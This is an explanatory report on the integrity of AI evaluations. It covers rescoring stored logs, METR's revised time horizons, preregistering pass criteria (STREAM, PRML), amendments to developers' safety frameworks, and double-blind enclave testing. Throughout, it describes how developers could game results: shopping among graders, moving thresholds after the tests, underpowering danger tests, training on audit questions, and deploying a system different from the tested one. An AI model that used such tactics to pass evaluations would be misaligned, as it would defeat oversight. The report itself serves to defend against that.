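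This history helps honest colleagues remember why they changed a score. To protect it from tampering by anyone else, evaluators need to seal the original log like an evidence bundle and store its digest elsewhere. They should make every edit in a copy, because even an honest exclusion changes the digest. Readers can then compare the two files to check that all the inputs and outputs are identical and that every changed score has a record explaining it.

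Some ordinary operations can also cause trouble. Converting a log to Inspect's newer, smaller format changes its digest even though the answers are the same. When evaluators retry a failed run, Inspect keeps the old log and writes a new one. It reruns every question that had an error, including any the evaluators had excluded, and the new result replaces the exclusion. For batches of evaluations, the `retry_cleanup` option deletes old logs from interrupted runs, so evaluators who have promised to account for every run should switch it off.

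### Two answer keys for 498 documents

In the drug example, only one model's score changed. A new answer key can also change which of two models is ahead. Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) studied this in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*. In their November 2026 audit, they kept the models' predictions fixed and changed only the scoring.

Lu and colleagues' main test used models that read a document and list the relations in it, such as a person's city of birth. The answer key for the dataset, DocRED, omitted many true relations, so finding one of them counted as a mistake. Other researchers later published a revised key, which adds 10,887 relations for the 498 documents in the test.

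Researchers in this field often report how much worse a model does on relations that span several sentences than on relations within a single sentence, and they treat a small gap as a sign that the model can connect information across a document. Lu and colleagues compared this gap for two models, measuring accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and false relations. The first model's gap was 0.031 larger than the second's with the original key (95 percent confidence interval, 0.017 to 0.046), but 0.005 smaller with the revised key (interval, −0.019 to 0.009). The two models are effectively tied under the revised key, but a paper that used the original could have reported a clear winner.

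In 57 such comparisons of two models, the order reversed 13 times. Three reversals came from changing the answer key and none from changing the scoring formula. The other ten came from changing the threshold, which is how confident a model must be in a relation for that relation to count as one of its answers.

These counts exaggerate the problem somewhat. All ten threshold reversals involved the same switch, from each system's own threshold to a fixed one of 0.5. For one family of models, this switch lowers F1 by 47 to 61 points on a 100-point scale, so few people would choose it for them. Lu and colleagues therefore describe the ten as one recurring contrast rather than ten separate ambiguities. Two of the three answer-key reversals were within the margin of error. Still, the rankings changed a lot in some comparisons. Agreement between two rankings ranged from 1, which means they are identical,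 down to −0.33, on a scale where −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

A new key cannot reverse the order of two models if the lead is larger than the combined size of the changes in their scores. Suppose model A leads model B by 5 points and the new key moves each score by 2 points. Even if A's score falls and B's rises, A still leads by 1 point. Consistent with this, when Lu and colleagues rescored 45 published systems on another dataset with a revised key, 88 of the 990 pairs changed places, and all 88 were statistical ties. On two programming benchmarks, stricter tests lowered scores considerably, in one case from 79 to 66 percent, but the order of the three models stayed the same.

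Rescoring also can't correct for flaws in the data the models were trained on. A method called DREEAM had been reported to beat one called ATLOP, but with the revised key it scored 2.15 points lower. Both models had learned from training data with the same omissions as the old key. When Lu and colleagues retrained them on corrected data, DREEAM led again by 0.48 points (interval, 0.07 to 0.88). The retraining is better evidence about the methods, because the rescoring compared only models trained on flawed data.

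The audit also has weaknesses. The published versions of the models scored 3.6 to 10 points below their reported results when Lu and colleagues ran them, so most of the DocRED tests use retrained substitutes. The audit plan dates from October 3, 2026, by the team's own clock, and has 147 amendments. Each is dated, so readers can follow the changes, but a plan amended so often did little to restrict the team. Some of the data predate the plan, and Lu and colleagues label the whole count of reversals exploratory.

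### What METR reran and what it recalculated

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has revised one of the best-known measures of AI progress in both ways, by running models again and by reanalyzing stored results. The measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR defines length by how long a human expert needs, and calculates the horizon by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures:

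P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the model should succeed on half of 12-hour tasks and 80 percent of three-hour tasks.

In January, METR (2026) released version 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because a description was confusing or the scoring had errors. METR also moved from its own software to Inspect. The new tasks required new runs, but METR retested only 14 of the 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and some were too far behind the best models to affect the trend.

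| Model | Horizon in version 1.0 | Horizon in version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Older models' time horizons fell and newer models' rose, so progress looked faster. The horizon's doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance. To check the effect of the software, it ran five models on the old tasks in both the old and new systems. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better in the old system. Rescoring stored answers avoids this complication because the answers stay the same.

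The second revision, on March 3, needed no new runs. METR's curve-fitting program included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, this pushed the 50 percent success point toward longer tasks. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

Later that month, METR (2026) examined how much other defensible choices would change the results. For Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model, the corrected horizon was 12 hours.

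| Change to the analysis | Effect on the horizon |
|---|---|
| Leave out the tasks that are public | Opus 4.6 falls to about 7 hours |
| Treat every task under 15 minutes as a success | Opus 4.6 falls to 9 hours |
| Use other reasonable curves | Recent models fall by up to 35% |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | Recent models fall by 10 to 15% |
| Allow for errors in the human times | The best models fall by perhaps 30%, but possibly by 0 or 60% |

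In the second row, giving the model better results oddly lowers its horizon. A few failures on very easy tasks make the program fit a shallow curve, which overstates success on long tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper. Anthropic told METR that the model had not trained on the public tasks, which might have explained the first row. METR thinks the model is simply good at that type of task.

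METR published these alternatives but kept its headline figures. Nearly all the results stayed within the original margins of error, which often range from half the estimate to double it.

METR has also kept a good record of the revisions. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lets readers view both versions and has a dated list of updates, including the March correction. However, METR called the figures version 1.1 both before and after that correction. It should have called the corrected figures 1.2, because two people who cite "version 1.1" for the same model could give different numbers.

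Because METR publishes its data, outsiders can reanalyze it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used more flexible curves and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Progress from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A blogger, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while accounting for humans' failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The trend is evidently more reliable than any single horizon. But about 85 percent of METR's tasks are private, so outsiders can recalculate the curves more easily than they can check how the runs were scored.

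METR's latest update may be harder to rescore. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented new results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. A program can apply a corrected answer key to thousands of stored answers in minutes, but people would have to reread the work to revise judgments like these, and they may remember their first verdict.

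### When rescoring becomes a search

Like METR, a company that wants its model to pass has several reasonable ways to analyze one set of results. Suppose the drug-interaction model's true score is 83 percent, and the company tries four grading models whose errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the highest of the four scores will be 85.1 percent, which is above the pass mark. Real graders tend to make some of the same mistakes, which reduces the gain, but the company can also vary the instructions, the answer key and the rule for partial credit.

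A sealed log doesn't prevent this, because the company can try every grader on copies and delete the scores it dislikes. The best protection is to commit to the grader before the run. If the grader turns out to have a bug, the evaluators should describe the bug and the planned fix, and timestamp that description and the new grader before using it. If an answer key is disputed, experts can review the questions without seeing the model's answers, so they cannot know which correction would raise the model's score.

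They should also rescore every model in the comparison. In the drug example, suppose a rival scored 84 percent with the faulty grader and would score 86 with the corrected one. A company that corrected only its own result would appear to lead 85 to 84, when it actually trails 85 to 86. A bug in shared software can affect many evaluations. In October 2026 Inspect's developers fixed two of its standard graders, which had been giving perfect scores whenever the correct answer became blank after the software tidied the text. Anyone who had used those graders on such questions would need to rescore every model they had tested.

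Lu and colleagues recommend declaring several acceptable scoring methods in advance, applying them all to the same predictions, and reporting a tie if the results conflict. This removes much of the reward for searching for a favorable method, but it can hide real differences. In their test on translation systems, 66 percent of the declared ties were false for translation between German and English, and 88 percent were false for translation between Chinese and English.

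Stored runs can be rescored only if the log contains the data the new method uses. Applying a new confidence threshold, for example, requires the model's confidence in each answer. Lu and colleagues could not apply one alternative rule to two of their systems because nobody had stored those figures. If evaluators keep such details and publish the outputs, outsiders can also try other graders. If the model passes with only one of ten reasonable graders, readers have good reason to doubt the pass, even if the company never admits to trying the other nine.

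## Fixing pass criteria in advance: reporting standards, PRML and company safety frameworks

Committing to a grader before the run doesn't help much if the evaluators can still choose the pass mark afterwards. Reports usually give the pass mark and the score together, so readers cannot tell whether the evaluators chose the pass mark before they saw the score. Several recent standards call for evaluators to make this clear, and a small project called PRML offers a tool for proving it. The timing matters most for the leading AI developers, which set their own limits on how dangerous a model may be.

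When a developer tests its model for danger, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, it wants a low score, unlike the company that sells the drug-interaction model. A high score may mean expensive safeguards or a delayed release, so the concern is that the developer raised the threshold after seeing the result.

### What would have changed the verdict

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A report scores one point, half a point or zero on each.

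For full credit on one criterion, the report must state which scores on a single test would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether the evaluators chose them before or after the run. In the paper's invented example, human novices score 60 percent on a multiple-choice test about laboratory problems. The evaluators register in advance that a score below 60 percent would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill. A higher score would be only weak evidence of danger, and they would need to test further.

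Another criterion concerns the overall conclusion. The report must state what evidence would have changed it, and whether the developer registered this in public or with a credible third party. In the example, the developer sends its rule to the British and American government institutes that test AI. The model moves to a higher risk tier if it meets at least three of five conditions:

- It beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
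- It improves novices' results by at least 30 percentage points.
- Testers get past its safeguards at least 40 percent of the time.
- Internal testers find a "major" increase in threat in four or more scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel thinks it needs stricter safeguards.

If the developer had not registered the threshold of three conditions, it could see that a model met three and then require four. The last two conditions leave the developer some freedom even under a registered rule, because its own staff judge what counts as "major" and it may choose the panel.

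STREAM grades only how an evaluation is reported. McCaslin and colleagues recommend choosing thresholds before seeing the scores, but a developer that admits to choosing them afterwards gets the same credit for disclosing the timing as one that registered them in advance. Readers learn from the disclosure when the thresholds were chosen, but they have to take the developer's word for it unless the registration is public or a third party confirms it.

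A threshold also means little if the evaluators can still decide how to test the model. McCaslin and colleagues include made-up results for a fictional model to show what a good report looks like:

| How the evaluators test the model | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard conditions | 47.3% | 68.8% |
| With additional supporting software | 52.6% | 71.2% |
| With additional software, more computing time and the best of five answers | 63.7% | 81.9% |

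With a threshold of 60 percent, the model's average score would be below the threshold in the first two rows and above it in the third, while its highest score would be above it in every row. The evaluators therefore need to register the testing conditions and whether the average or the highest score counts, along with the threshold. Otherwise, a developer that wants a low score can put less effort into the test.

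### Plans that evaluators may revise

STREAM applies to the finished report, while PREP-Eval is a procedure for the whole evaluation. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. At the end of the third phase, evaluators submit their plan to a repository that timestamps it. At the end of the sixth, they add the final report and explain every departure from the plan. The accompanying paper, *PREP-Eval*, describes the plan as "not carved in stone, but pre-registered" and suggests it could serve as the requirements in an evaluation contract.

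PREP-Eval leaves a lot of room for revision. Evaluators run pilot tests after they register and may then adjust the protocol. Later, they look through the full data for unexpected patterns and may adjust the analysis before they carry it out. This is reasonable for researchers who want to understand a model's weaknesses, but it is risky for a pass mark, because evaluators could lower the mark after seeing the scores. They would have to disclose the change, but the procedure would not prevent it.

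The US government's guidance is at an earlier stage. In January 2026 NIST released a draft, AI 800-2, for comment until March 31. According to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are preliminary and voluntary. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, reports that one of the draft's main recommendations is to start by documenting what the evaluators want to measure and how they will use the results. How much this restricts them depends on the wording. A hospital fixes a pass mark if it writes "we will buy the model if it scores at least 85 percent", but not if it writes "the results will inform our decision".

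NIST does not appear to have published a final version. In July, guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, still linked to the initial draft. That guidance does not cover how to interpret results, so it leaves out most questions about pass marks. NIST has meanwhile released another draft for comment, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift studies measure how much better people do a task with a model than with ordinary tools such as web search.

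In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that independent auditors should be able to define the measures and criteria instead of just checking the ones a company has picked. They write that developers can currently substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information.

Brundage and colleagues also want to protect audit criteria from gaming, which can conflict with announcing them in advance. A developer that knows the exact test and threshold can train its model to pass that test. An auditor can avoid this by publishing a cryptographic commitment to the criteria before the test and revealing the criteria afterward.

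### An empty field for 635 benchmarks

Evaluators seldom provide even a link to a plan. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) combined public information on 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results in one database, which includes a field for a link to a preregistration. The paper reports that this field was filled for 0.0 percent of benchmarks. One link among 635 benchmarks would have rounded to 0.2 percent, so there were none.

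The zero is better evidence that people who look up a score cannot find a preregistered plan than that no plans exist. Programs fill most of the database from existing public sources, and Ghosh and colleagues deliberately leave most decisions made before a run to separate preregistration systems. The other field they report at 0.0 percent relies on developers to fill it in voluntarily. Documentation was also sparse in general, with the typical benchmark scoring 10.7 percent for completeness, equivalent to three of 28 fields.

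Some researchers do publish plans with digests. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for changes in a model's persona during long coding sessions, comes with 15 preregistration documents and a list of their SHA-256 digests. Thirteen of the documents are marked as locked between April 23 and 29, 2026, and the other two are drafts awaiting signature.

Peer review required the authors to be anonymous. Removing their names from six documents changed the digests, so those six failed the check while the other nine passed. These edits were harmless, but a digest cannot show whether someone removed a name or rewrote a threshold. Researchers can avoid this problem by putting their names in a separate file before they hash the plan.

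*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), a preregistered study of how reliably language models work as measuring instruments, fixed a pass mark of 0.99 for one test before the test period opened. The paper also discloses a lapse in another part of the study, where the researchers froze the rules for one stage after two early results had come in. It therefore never describes that part as fully fixed in advance. The published archives include a failed run, an abandoned one and a voided one, each with its own digest.

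### PRML's nine fields

PRML (Pre-Registered ML Manifest) is an open file format for recording a pass criterion before a run. Its founder has paid for the work since April 2026 and set up a company in Estonia for it in August. The founder cites the new guidance as evidence of demand, saying that NIST's draft compares documenting criteria in advance to scientific preregistration and that Brundage and colleagues recommend preregistering evaluation protocols.

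In the first draft of the format, a file for the drug-interaction model could look like this:

```
version: "prml/0.1"
claim_id: "(a unique identifier)"
created_at: "2026-03-01T09:00:00Z"
metric: "accuracy"
comparator: ">="
threshold: 0.85
dataset:
  id: "drug-interactions-200"
  hash: "(SHA-256 digest of the question file)"
seed: 42
producer:
  id: "example-company"
```

The seed is a number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. The procedure has four steps:

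1. A program puts the file into a standard form, with the fields in alphabetical order and the same character encoding and line endings every time. Two people who enter the same content then get the same digest.
2. The program computes the file's SHA-256 digest.
3. An independent authority timestamps the digest. The company can also enter it in Rekor, a public log.
4. After the run, anyone can check the file on their own computer. The answer is PASS, FAIL or TAMPERED.

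The founder claims only that this procedure "proves the bar was locked first". It does not prove that the result is correct.

The founder also acknowledges a larger gap. PRML has no standard way to connect the file to evidence from the run, and fixing this is the most expensive item in a six-month plan, at $13,000 out of $30,000. Until then, a company whose model averaged 83 percent could report 86, and nobody could tell from the sealed file that the score was false. A file of pass criteria also cannot prove which model produced a score.

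The nine fields also do not specify the model, the grader or the number of runs. In the earlier example, the model's five runs averaged 83 percent and the best scored 86. Both figures count as "accuracy", so the company could report either a pass or a fail against the same sealed threshold. It would need to timestamp a fuller plan together with the PRML file to rule this out.

A published example of the format shows another weakness. It names a well-known set of test images as the dataset but gives the SHA-256 digest of an empty file, evidently as a placeholder. A timestamp would seal this digest just as securely as a real one, and nobody would notice the mismatch until they hashed the images themselves.

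### Three decision rules in 29 case studies

To show that the problem is real, PRML's founder examined published tests from Singapore. The Global AI Assurance Sandbox connects companies that build or use generative AI applications with specialist testers (OECD, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, 2026). A government agency and the AI Verify Foundation launched it in July 2025 after a pilot that began in February. An overview from the foundation lists risks for participants to consider, such as made-up answers and the disclosure of private data.

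According to the founder, the sandbox asks participants in writing to publish their pass thresholds. The founder read all 29 case studies from the 2025 and 2026 rounds and could work out the decision rule in only three. Just one gave an explicit numerical threshold.

That threshold was 80 percent, from a long-standing American guideline on discrimination in hiring. The guideline says that the selection rate for any group should be at least 80 percent of the rate for the group with the highest rate. If a hiring tool selects 50 percent of men and 38 percent of women, the ratio is 76 percent and the tool falls short. Because the company used an existing threshold, readers have less reason to suspect that it chose the number to fit the result. It could still have chosen which groups to compare or which applicants to include for that purpose.

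The count should be treated with caution because the founder who did it sells a remedy for missing thresholds, but the founder also published the verdict on each document, so others can check it. The more important limitation is that testers may have agreed on a threshold with the client and left it out of the public case study. Some may also have been looking for faults to repair rather than deciding whether something passed or failed.

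### An objection from an assurance firm

One assurance firm told the founder that its assessment plan already fixes the criteria before testing begins. The founder calls this the best objection so far and accepts that an extra tool may be less necessary than it seemed.

The objection is strong when the client is the only reader. An independent firm that holds the plan can do what a journal does for a Registered Report, because it knows what the company promised and can refuse to certify a different result. Outsiders are in a weaker position because they usually do not see the plan, and the company under assessment often pays the firm and could ask it to agree to an amendment. A timestamped digest of the existing plan would help them, and the firm could create one with almost no extra work and no new file format.

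PRML has hardly any users so far. Its founder has written versions in four programming languages, and the UK AI Security Institute lists an adapter for its Inspect software in a catalogue of extensions. But an audit of PRML's registry found that it had two separate producers and that a programming error had raised the count to eight. By late August 2026 the project had received no outside funding, and no customer had completed a deal for a paid trial.

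The founder has said publicly that they will stop developing PRML and only maintain it unless, by February 1, 2027, somebody makes a PRML receipt a condition for accepting an evaluation, a paid project closes, or an established evaluation framework builds in PRML as an option.

The project's funding page originally set different criteria, with December 1, 2026 as the date and adoption by a framework as the test. On August 29 the founder published a correction with a later deadline and more ways to succeed, and said that an internal record already contained both changes. The founder openly marked the change as a correction and described the old criteria. But outsiders cannot check when the internal record changed, because the founder did not timestamp its digest.

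### Safety frameworks that developers can amend

The best-known pass criteria in AI are in the safety frameworks of large developers. A framework sets capability thresholds beyond which a model would be too dangerous to train or release without stronger protection. The developer tests each new model, compares the results with these thresholds and decides what to do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the frameworks of 12 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, contain a clause on updating the policy. The company that sets the thresholds and runs the tests can therefore also amend the framework.

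Developers have good reasons to amend their frameworks. They wrote the first ones in 2023, when they knew much less about what later models could do or which tests would be informative. A threshold that nobody could revise might require useless precautions or miss a new danger. When a developer amends its framework matters more than whether it does, because it usually has most of its test results some time before it releases a model and could revise a threshold after seeing them.

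Many thresholds are also too vague for a timestamp to help much. If a framework forbids releasing a model that could cause "severe" harm, the developer can leave the text unchanged and still wait until after the tests to decide what "severe" means.

OpenAI's framework changed considerably between versions. The company published the first, labeled a beta, in December 2023 and replaced it on April 15, 2025.

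| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers tracked | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
| Risk or capability levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, critical |
| Condition for release | A risk of medium or lower after safeguards | For a model with high capability, safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk |
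| If a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | No equivalent clause | OpenAI may adjust its requirements |

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini the next day, April 16. They were the first models it assessed under the new version. OpenAI must have had most of their test results when it published that version.

The company gave reasons for the main changes. It said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as through its rules against using its products for political campaigning. It also promised to confirm that the risks had changed before using the clause about competitors, to announce any adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

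Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-wrote the paper by Brundage and colleagues, accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments. The old version of its safety framework had promised tests on copies of a model that OpenAI had trained further for a particular kind of misuse. Adler pointed out that the new version no longer generally required these tests, and that OpenAI had left this out of its list of changes. The criticism is serious because a model with this extra training may show abilities that the ordinary version does not. Even if the new rule was sensible, readers who relied on the list would have missed the change.

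The dates do not show that OpenAI changed the framework to let o3 pass. Its safety advisers concluded that neither model reached the high level in any of the three remaining categories. But OpenAI had rated an earlier model, o1, as medium for persuasion, the highest rating that allowed release under the old rules. The report on o3 gave no persuasion rating, so readers cannot tell whether o3's would have been low enough for release under those rules.

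On May 14, 2025, Anthropic also amended its framework to exclude sophisticated insiders from the attackers that one of its security standards had to cover. On May 22 it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic listed the change in the framework's version history. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected that a company should not lower a requirement just before it has to meet it.

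### Rules for changing the rules

Newer rules make such amendments easier to see. METR (2025) compiled a guide to what a framework should contain, based partly on California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Developers that sign the EU code promise to keep a list of changes that gives the date, the version number, and how and why they changed the text.

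These rules give safety frameworks something like the edit history of a trial registry, but they do not require a developer to judge a model by the thresholds in force when testing began. Under the California rule, a developer could change a threshold the day before a release and explain the change four weeks later.

Developers could close this gap by publishing a timestamped statement, before the final tests begin, of which framework version will apply to a model. If they then amended the framework before the release, they could publish the verdict under both versions, much as METR lets readers compare two versions of its time horizons. Publishing both would do little harm to a developer with a good reason for the change. Under this approach, OpenAI would have rated o3 on persuasion one last time.

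Outsiders could also help set the thresholds. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) collected the views of 166 experts in 2024, who generally agreed that several groups of stakeholders should set thresholds. Requiring an outside body's consent to move a threshold would stop a developer from changing it alone after an inconvenient test result. The outside body would need to see the proposed change before the results, or it could face the same pressure to fit the threshold to a model that is ready for release.

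## Double-blind testing: proving which model and which questions were used

A registered pass mark doesn't show which model the evaluators tested or which questions they asked. An outsider could check both by inspecting the model and the questions, but the evaluators and the developer each have good reasons to refuse. If the evaluators reveal their questions, the developer could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. A developer that hands over its model's weights risks losing its most valuable property. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluations must protect both sides' secrets and that existing methods protect the evaluators' secrets especially poorly.

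In August 2026 Google and four other organizations announced two double-blind tests, in which the evaluators could not see the model's weights and the developer could not see the questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes them as the first of their kind for a proprietary, frontier-class model.

### Two secrets in one machine

Both sides loaded their secrets into an enclave, a computer or part of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it.

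| Organization | Role in the pilots |
|---|---|
| Google | Supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the cloud computer |
| OpenMined, a nonprofit | Wrote PySyft, the software that managed the exchange |
| AVERI, a nonprofit that studies AI auditing | Ran the first test and graded the answers |
| MLCommons, which develops benchmarks | Supplied the questions for AVERI's test |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Ran the second test with its own questions |

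AVERI's questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and no model had processed them before. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The Singapore institute tried to get the model to produce content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the questions nor the model's responses.

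Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The two sides agree on a test. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluators gather the questions and the code that analyzes the answers.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
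3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed digest of its software and checks it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, the two sides exchange mock versions of the model and the questions to work with.
5. Each side uploads its real files and code, and may black out parts of the code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to one or both sides, as they agreed beforehand.

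For the sixth step, Trask and colleagues propose a way for the evaluators to approve code they cannot fully read. Even the most secret program consists of elementary operations that are public, such as adding two tables of numbers. A checking program confirms that the blacked-out parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluators then know that the hidden code cannot pass their questions to the developer.

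### How attestation works

Attestation is a signed statement from secure hardware about which program it is running. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that anyone can use to check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. When the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware up to the application. The chip then signs these hashes.

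An evaluator who requests this report includes a new nonce, which the chip signs along with the digests. The nonce prevents a dishonest operator from replaying a report signed when the machine was running different software. It doesn't hide anything in this case.

The evaluator compares the digests with the expected ones, but a digest means little to someone who doesn't know which program it came from. Ideally, developers publish the source code and make the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the code gets an identical file and digest. A single honest person can then expose a substituted program by compiling the code and getting a different digest.

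Enclaves still require some trust. According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break the guarantees. Outsiders can sometimes break them too. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes a prototype for running safety benchmarks in Amazon's enclaves, cites research on several kinds of attack, including some that use side channels, which are indirect clues such as how long a computation takes. The signed digests identify the enclave's software, so users can refuse versions with known flaws.

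### What the pilots left unproven

Nobody published a score for Gemini. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers from its test, then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. The pilots therefore tested the method, and the public learned nothing about the model's safety. They still went well beyond a 2024 trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public dataset.

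Trask and colleagues put the extra computing below 5 percent, but they took this figure from NVIDIA, which makes the chip, and did not measure it in the pilots. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites another study that found about 20 percent on the same type of chip. Either amount would be manageable for a test of a few thousand questions. The pilots mainly required people's time, for legal agreements and code review.

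Trask and colleagues disclose that the pilots also fell short of the design. Google's software for running Gemini contained proprietary components that the team could not replace in time, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all the code or check it against the approved list. Outsiders could not reproduce the operating system's builds, because each build uses a private signing key. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

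The last point is the most serious. Enclaves are most convincing when the cloud provider has no stake in the result, but here Google owned the model, supplied the computer and vouched for the attestation. AVERI was trying to keep its questions from Google with a system that partly relied on Google's honesty. There is no sign that Google abused this position. Future evaluators could reduce the problem by using another company's cloud and an independent service to verify the attestation.

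Developers also need some protection from evaluators. Google could not see the questions, so it could not check whether AVERI's report covered all of them or only those the model handled badly. Evaluators could publish a commitment to their question set before the run and have the enclave recompute the commitment from the questions it receives. If the two sides later disagreed, an arbitrator could open the commitment and read the questions in confidence.

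AVERI took no payment for the work. It refuses cash from leading AI companies but accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's. More auditors may soon need this kind of access. MINT Research reports that from January 1, 2028, an Illinois law will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits.

### From the tested model to the one customers use

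Even if the drug-interaction model passes a double-blind test, a pharmacist needs to know that the company sells the model that was tested. If the enclave hashes the model's weights during the test and includes the digest in its signed result, the digest identifies the tested model without revealing the weights.

Anyone can hash a downloadable model such as Llama 4 and compare the digests. Customers cannot do this with a model that runs only on the company's servers, and a digest on the company's website doesn't prove what the servers are running. The servers would need to run in enclaves too and report the digest of the weights they have loaded.

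Outsiders cannot tell whether the model tested in the Gemini pilots is the one Google sells, because the report by Trask and colleagues contains no digest of the weights. Google streamed the weights into the enclave separately, and they are not among the layers of software that the report lists as measured.

Matching weights would not be enough either, because a model's behavior also depends on the system around it:

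| Part of the system | How behavior could change although the weights stay the same |
|---|---|
| System prompt | An instruction to keep answers short makes the model leave out warnings |
| Filters | The company tests the model with a filter for dangerous advice and sells it without one |
| Routing | The service sends questions that look easy to a cheaper model |
| Numerical precision | The server rounds the weights more coarsely to save computing power |
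| Tools | The model loses access to a database of drug interactions |

The company should therefore list the digests of all these parts in a manifest and publish the manifest's digest. Parts of this already exist commercially. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in an enclave. Its public attestation policy specifies the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt.

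A company may have good reasons to change its filters every week, for instance to block a new way of extracting dangerous advice. Each update changes the manifest's digest, so a mismatch doesn't always indicate fraud. The company could publish each new manifest with a date and a reason, and agree with the evaluators in advance which changes require a new test.

The developer must also commit to the model before seeing the audit questions. Otherwise, it could train the model on them and only then publish the digest. The tested and deployed models would still match, but the score would mostly measure memorization. In the pilots, Google never saw the questions, so evaluators can also reuse them on a later model.

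### Audrey Tang's three steps

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, has proposed applying these ideas to every model a company releases. Tang points out that outsiders cannot currently tell whether the "Model 4.5" they use today is the one they will use tomorrow. In Tang's view, makers of proprietary operating systems do better because they can identify exactly what they have shipped by giving each component a digest.

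Tang's first step is for developers to include a digest in the name of each deployed version and make its answers repeatable, so that others can replay a test. The second is to run the safety tests for the system card, the report that accompanies a new model, inside an enclave. The enclave would produce a permanent record with complete transcripts, digests of the inputs and an attestation. The third is to deposit an exact copy of the deployed system with a custodian and commit to a rule for releasing it, for example once public models surpass it on every risk that developers track. Once the copy is released, anyone could check the digest and rerun the tests.

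The third step is the most original because, unlike Anthropic's promise to preserve its old weights, it would eventually let everyone examine the model. A developer that falsified its transcripts would know that the evidence against it was due to become public. But the example release rule is open to dispute, since a developer could insist for years that its old model was still more dangerous than the public ones. An outside body would have to decide when to release the weights, and the custodian would have to protect them from theft until then.

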